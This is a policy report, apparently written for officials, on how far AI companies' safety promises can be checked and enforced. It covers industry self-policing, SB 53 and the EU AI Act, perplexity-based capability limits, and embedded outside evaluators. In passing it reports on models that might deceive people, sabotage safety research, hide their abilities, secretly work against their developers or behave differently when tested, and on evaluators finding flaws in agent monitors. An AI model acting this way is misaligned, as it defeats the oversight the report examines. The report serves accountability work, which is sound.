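| Regulator behind the scheme | Could close a plant | None tied to the programme | No general power to stop a launch |
| Inspection | Teams of about 20, every two years | Self-assessment | Internal checks and an outside auditor |
| Cost of failing | Bad grade, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | None in practice | No set penalty |
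| Standard | Common grades from 1 to 5 | Practices without targets | Mostly each company's own |

The oil spill commission warned that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

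AI companies do face some outside pressure. California and the EU can enforce their disclosure rules, and the NSA has reportedly rejected some models in private. But government power helps only if officials use it to support safety. The Pentagon used its power to punish Anthropic for keeping a safeguard, so a developer could reasonably conclude that caution is sometimes riskier for its business than dropping a safeguard.

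One AI company's failure already affects how policymakers treat the others. Chi Onwurah and Elizabeth Warren both responded to a single company's conduct by questioning self-policing in general. Companies therefore have some reason to care about how the others behave.

That reason is probably weaker for AI companies than it was for nuclear operators, who competed much less because the government regulated their business so closely. An AI company can hope to win customers from a rival that has an accident. This may be a false hope, since Barnett and King cite research showing that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Even so, a developer racing its rivals may not spend much time helping them become safer.

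The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could borrow engineers from one utility to inspect another because nuclear plants used a few well-known designs and the utilities had few secrets to keep from each other. AI companies would be much less willing to show a competitor's engineers how they train their models. Oil companies also worried about revealing information to competitors, and their executives wanted assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

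An inspection body could instead rely on its own experts, if it could afford them. INPO matched industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010, about ten times what CAISI receives now. AI companies could easily pay for a similar body, but they would then be funding their own inspectors, which is what INPO's critics object to.

Inspectors of AI companies would also have to visit much more often. INPO's schedule of one visit every two years suits a reactor that will run for decades. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to GPT-6 Astra that September, so an inspector on INPO's schedule would miss whole generations of models.

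Expulsion deters carelessness only if membership is worth having. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance, whereas a developer that left the accord would keep its models and its customers. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums for catastrophic AI risks, because they have no record of such losses.

The government could give companies a reason to join a safety institute. The oil spill commission pointed out that companies need federal permission to drill offshore, and that the government could require them to join an institute first. The government could likewise make membership a condition of federal contracts for AI companies. The commission also insisted that the oil industry's main lobbying group should not run the institute, because the group had a record of opposing safety rules.

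Having only a few frontier developers should make an agreement easier to reach and free-riding easier to spot. But it would also make expulsion harder, since expelling one of, say, six members would leave a large part of the industry outside the scheme. It would also do nothing about developers that never joined.

The lack of a settled safety standard may be the biggest obstacle. INPO could give a plant a 4 because experienced operators broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looked like. AI researchers do not yet agree on this for models, so a similar grade for a model could give officials false confidence. Inspectors could start with easier questions, such as whether a company protects its model weights properly and whether it ran the tests it promised.

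## What makes a company's commitment checkable and binding?

A company's commitment is checkable if it is specific enough to break and outsiders can see whether the company has broken it. It is binding if the company faces consequences for breaking it. California and the EU have set legal penalties for breaking some of the promises AI companies make. But the companies still decide much of what they promise, and no regulator appears to have penalised a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework.

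### Three tests

An official who receives a promise from a company can ask whether it is specific enough to be broken, whether an outsider could tell if the company broke it, and whether the company would face any consequences for breaking it.

OpenAI made a vague promise on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports. The pledge may be sincere, but people disagree about what superintelligence is and when humanity would have surrendered control, so OpenAI could nearly always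 argue that it had kept its word. Outsiders would not see the decisions that mattered, and the pledge includes no penalty for breaking it.

Anthropic made a much more precise promise the same day. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that safety and security work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts. Nobody outside the company would normally see a breach, and Anthropic would face no consequences for one that stayed hidden.

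Other promises are easy to check but not binding. Anyone could see that Mistral and Z.ai had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, but the Seoul commitments set no penalty for missing it.

Vague wording can also cause disputes when both sides mean well. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that by December OpenAI and one of those evaluators, Apollo Research, were arguing in public over whether the company had provided it. Employees at a large company don't all see the same things, so the promise could cover a lot of access or very little.

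### Verifiable claims

Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and people can offer evidence, though not necessarily proof, of how likely it is to be true. They made ten recommendations for producing more such evidence, covering institutions, software and hardware. For example, companies could pay outsiders who find safety flaws, or keep audit trails (records that let a regulator trace the steps that led to an accident). At least one lab could also measure in detail the computing power that a single project used.

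Such measurements would have helped outsiders check OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its computing power on controlling very capable AI. If OpenAI had recorded its use of computing power by project and let outsiders inspect the records, they could have settled much of the dispute by adding up the figures, though they would still have needed a rule for which projects counted.

Brundage and colleagues also warned that some important claims can't be verified and that verification alone would not make companies behave responsibly. A company could truthfully report that it had decided to take a serious risk. So governments also need to give companies reasons to act in the public interest.

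Bommasani and colleagues brought similar ideas to California under the slogan "trust but verify". They recommended that the state use companies' expertise by requiring them to publish information about their systems, to standards that policymakers set. The state would also create independent ways to check that information, including legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. It would collect reports of harm after a model's release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome.

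Officials are harder to deceive when they rely on several sources. A company can mislead an official who reads only the company's documents, but lying is much riskier when employees, outside testers and users may contradict those documents.

### Costly signals

Until officials can check a company's promises, they can look for costly signals. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

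- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example to build testing facilities.
- Instalment costs come later and keep coming, as when a company agrees to let others verify its systems for years.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the company may recover some of the money. Research into making models easier to interpret could pay for itself by improving the product.

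CSET's example of instalment costs was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic presumably gave up more potential customers the longer it waited.

The idea of costly signals comes from research on how countries avoid war. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls them the most famous solution to the basic problem that people can't credibly reveal their intentions when others know they have a reason to bluff.

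In the earlier example, an official put the probability that a company was responsible at 0.7. Suppose 60% of responsible companies would delay an important model by six weeks for safety reasons, but only 20% of irresponsible ones would. A delay then triples the odds that the company is responsible, and the probability rises to 0.88. If a delay hurt companies so little that half of the irresponsible ones would accept it too, the probability would rise only to 0.74.

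Outsiders often can't tell how much a company gave up to send a signal. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, and Tech Trenches reports that the company's shares rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. If markets reward companies for announcing delays, careless companies will want to announce them too. Even so, the lost time probably did set Anthropic back somewhat.

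In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. That disclosure is better evidence than the November announcement, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But Anthropic was also more careful about what it promised there. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the prospectus said that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

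### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some voluntary promises legally enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these developers must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The relevant dangers include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack autonomously and evading human control (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The developer must also describe how it protects its models from theft.

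The company then has to follow the framework. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical incident is narrow and did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

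Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing a developer for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI it is trivial. A lawsuit might still worry a large company, because it could make internal documents public.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, meaning it might enable significant cyber harm.

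The framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was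 relying on substitute tests.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have taken public action on the complaint since.

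SB 53 helped here by making OpenAI legally accountable for its framework. Outsiders could also compare the framework with the safety report and spot a possible breach within days. The weak point was the framework's wording, which OpenAI had written itself. If regulators accept a company's later explanation of an unclear rule, companies will benefit from writing unclear rules. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a regulator could read frameworks the same way. Judges may hesitate to allow this when the result is a penalty, so requiring companies to settle ambiguities before release would be safer.

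### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates a dedicated office to oversee developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, so New York, like California, mainly holds companies to plans they write themselves.

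The EU has gone further in deciding what those plans should contain. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
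|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Contents of the safety plan | Mostly the company's choice | Mostly the company's choice | The code prescribes many of the steps |
| Who sees the plan | The public | The public | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
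| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the highest EU fine would be $600 million. That is enough to affect a decision about whether to skip a safeguard, but a $1 million fine probably isn't.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act binds Meta anyway, which limits what officials can learn from its refusal.

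The European Commission has been able to fine these companies only since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined any yet. The EU also gives the public less to check, because under the code companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and publish summaries only where necessary. A watchdog like the Midas Project would find it harder to spot a breach in Europe, so more depends on the AI Office's staff.

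### Do companies promise less when promises are binding?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise can protect itself by promising less. SB 53 does little to prevent this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The timing of companies' retreats only weakly supports this objection. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, but it did not cite legal liability as a reason. OpenAI had weakened its framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Companies were already promising less without legal pressure, although the law may have given them another reason to do so.

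A shorter list of promises can also be more useful to officials. If a company promises ten safeguards and delivers six without saying which, officials can't rely on any of them. Suppose instead that it promises only seven, because the law will hold it to them, and delivers them all. Officials then know which safeguards they still need to provide themselves.

Companies also have commercial reasons to promise more than the law requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices. When he asked them to give this reason to the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates say this to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would make the effect less reliable.

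The objection is still a good argument against leaving the contents of a framework entirely to companies. Legislators can set a minimum, as the EU's code partly does. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require by law that companies monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen their security throughout development. Legislators could also require notice before a company weakens its framework. SB 53 lets a company announce a change up to 30 days after making it, when it is too late for anyone to respond.

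### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of commitment, in which companies would agree not to build models beyond a measured level of ability until they could monitor them well enough. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements.

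A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

log-perplexity = average of −log P(actual next token)

A lower number means better predictions. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

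OpenAI measured its models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He thinks a measure like this will remain informative when other tests become too easy, and that developers could use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

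A limit of this kind would be specific, because a model's score either exceeds it or doesn't. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. OpenAI has not said who would verify that companies stay within a limit or what would happen to a company that exceeded it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores either, because the test text is private.

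Companies can make their scores comparable if they cooperate. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested one of its models on the same text and published a score of 0.819. Microsoft also divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Most other developers don't, so comparing their scores would require a different unit and a shared set of test texts.

Publishing the scores was evidence that OpenAI was serious, since it showed competitors how far the company had got. On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the exchange but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

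His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then improve their models with reinforcement learning, which can make them far more capable while barely changing the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

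| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below 0.88, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

This makes the limit easy to game. A developer could stay within it by pretraining a smaller model and then using much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. A developer might also train on less text that resembles the test, so that the model's score understated its general ability. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem with its test on code, which it said is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

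Kaplan works for a competitor, but his argument is convincing, partly because Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki also proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the criticism is strongest against a limit based on loss alone.

Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. This would cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, so a model might behave well in Kaplan's tests and differently in use.

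A measured threshold in a law can quickly go out of date. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If he counted operations the way the law does, those models fall below its threshold, and the law's duties for each new frontier model don't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to plan for replacing such measures as well as updating the numbers.

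## Can outside testers and auditors stand in for trust?

Outside testers and auditors can check some of what an AI company tells policymakers, but policymakers then have to trust the testers. How much the testers can confirm depends mostly on what the company lets them see. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices, which makes much deeper checks possible. But each company picked its own evaluators, and no law requires either to continue the arrangement.

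### What each level of access can confirm

An outsider with only public documents can confirm that a company published its safety framework on time and can look for contradictions, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The outsider can't confirm that the company ran the tests it describes or reported all the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how companies report tests of chemical and biological dangers. Companies would disclose what each test covers, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. These reports would be easier for outsiders to criticise, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company to tell the truth.

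Access to a released model lets outsiders test claims about the product itself. They can rerun a published benchmark or check whether the model refuses to help with a weapon. In 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attack exploiting them worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But tests of a released model come too late to affect the decision to release it. They also reveal little about what the model could do without its safeguards, or about stronger models the company keeps for itself.

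If outsiders test a model before release, the company can still delay the release or add safeguards. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them use their own methods. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

Testers at this stage can partly confirm a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, especially if they get a version without safeguards, as CAISI often does. They can't be sure, because models may behave differently in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test.

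Testing before release also doesn't cover what the company does with a model internally. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. The break-in at Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests later supported that argument.

Outsiders need to see internal records and talk to staff to check most of the promises in a safety framework. They can then find out whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether its safeguards work inside the company. In early 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

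Evaluators with this access can also compare what a company says publicly with what it says privately. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version of the same report, which put the most likely speed-up just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than the private one, though not false, and an official who had only the public report could not have known about the difference.

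Evaluators can also find that a company reached the right conclusion on poor evidence. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating AI research was low. But it thought the report's evidence did not adequately support this, and relied partly on other evidence to reach its own conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and published both its original review and an updated one. Officials should care about this kind of finding because the company may later offer equally poor evidence for a conclusion that is false.

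Even an evaluator who works on-site at an AI company can't prove that they have seen every relevant record or guarantee that a model will stay safe. They can report how large a risk seems to be, but policymakers have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Government testing, METR at Anthropic and OpenAI's assessors

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so neither depends on the companies for money. Both also know more about national security than most private evaluators. But their testing agreements are voluntary, so a company can refuse them access. The public also learns little from much of this work. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. A member of Congress who wants to rely on its tests may have to ask for a private briefing.

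With *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic went further than its competitors. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share these details when they really matter.

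Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction went too far.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is creating three tiers, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So when a company says independent evaluators have reviewed its work, an official should ask what terms the evaluators worked under.

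OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the employee-like access that Altman had promised. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
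- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of these tasks is to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Policymakers need an outsider to check this more than anything else. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he listed this check as the first part of their job.

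The assessors also have limited access to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know there is a gap.

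Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

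| | CAISI and UK AISI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR's donors, who include UK AISI but no AI companies | METR takes no money from AI companies; Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Who sets the scope | The institute and the company, by agreement | METR, within Anthropic's limits on what it can see | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement |
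| Who may redact | The rules do not appear to be public | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Who may publish | The institutes have published some results, but the rules do not appear to be public | METR, without Anthropic's approval | Each assessor, with limits such as the ones on staff interviews and internal models |

OpenAI defends itself by saying that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Transluce plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. These are reasonable first steps, but OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

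The companies might have offered less if nobody had pushed them. As recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. Anthropic said this description did not accurately reflect all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence in September.

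Companies had reason to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access, because an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. But some of the information that a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, is also what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A similar conflict arises over when to publish findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise.

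### Can policymakers trust the evaluators?

A favourable report is informative only to the extent that the evaluator is willing and able to write an unfavourable one. In the earlier example, an official thought there was a 0.7 probability that a company was responsible. If an auditor passes 95% of responsible companies and 30% of irresponsible ones, a pass raises that probability to 0.88.

Suppose the company can quietly hire three such auditors and publish only a favourable report. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, an irresponsible company has a 66% chance of passing at least one audit. A published pass then raises the probability to only 0.78.

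Anthropic and OpenAI named their embedded evaluators before the work was finished, so they can't easily hide an unfavourable result. But they could still choose evaluators they expected to be lenient. Companies had more room to hide results in an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and each could redact material or withdraw. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

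The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered on its own.

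Anthropic seems to accept the point about money. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

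METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it still depends on the companies for access, and they might not invite it back after a critical report.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

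Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. His argument about independence is weaker, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its evidence and found weaknesses in its monitoring. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. If Anthropic did remove METR after a harsh report, policymakers would learn a lot from that.

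Evaluators are also short of expertise, partly because nobody has much of it yet. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the outside researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

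New funding is helping evaluators with staffing. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times what CAISI receives in a year. As evaluators learn more secrets, they become more attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

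Some policymakers distrust the evaluators for political reasons. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has dismissed outside assessments. Some officials also worry about evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger. They suspect people from this movement will exaggerate the risks.

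Gyges worries about nearly the opposite, that METR is too close to Anthropic to be tough on it. Officials can test both suspicions by checking whether errors in METR's published work consistently lean one way. So far the record fits neither very well. METR agreed with Anthropic in May that one catastrophic risk was low, but in its review of the August report it thought Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

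Officials who still have doubts can use several evaluators with different backers. Accenture has a commercial interest in pleasing a large partner but no obvious attachment to a social movement. METR takes no company money but has friends in the labs. If both reached the same conclusion, either bias would be a less likely explanation. Government testers would add a third view, though sceptics of the current administration may trust them least.

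### Making auditors independent by law

Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer, since companies also hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the collapse in 2001 of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its misleading accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the law created a body to inspect audit firms and banned those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the board, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. Financial auditors have a big advantage over AI evaluators because they can compare a company's accounts with detailed and widely accepted rules.

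California has started to write similar rules for AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, anyone in the state who audits whether a company's AI controls meet state law will have to register. Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who in the previous 12 months was materially responsible for its subject at that company. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

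Auditors can also apply for a voluntary government credential as an Independent Verification Organization. The credential will probably be a better guide to how good they are than registration, which mostly shows the state who they are and what they do.

California's new AI laws do not require any AI company to have an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", but companies can still assess themselves without an outside auditor. They do have some reason to hire one, because under one of the laws an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm caused by AI. However, companies could look for an easy audit to protect themselves in court, which makes the rules on independence even more important.

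The laws may also not cover some of the most useful work. They would probably cover an audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework, since SB 53 requires developers to do so, but they may not cover a study of whether its models might deceive people if no state law depends on the answer.

On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier AI companies. If California made that compulsory, the auditors would have a right to stay, which METR lacks at Anthropic.

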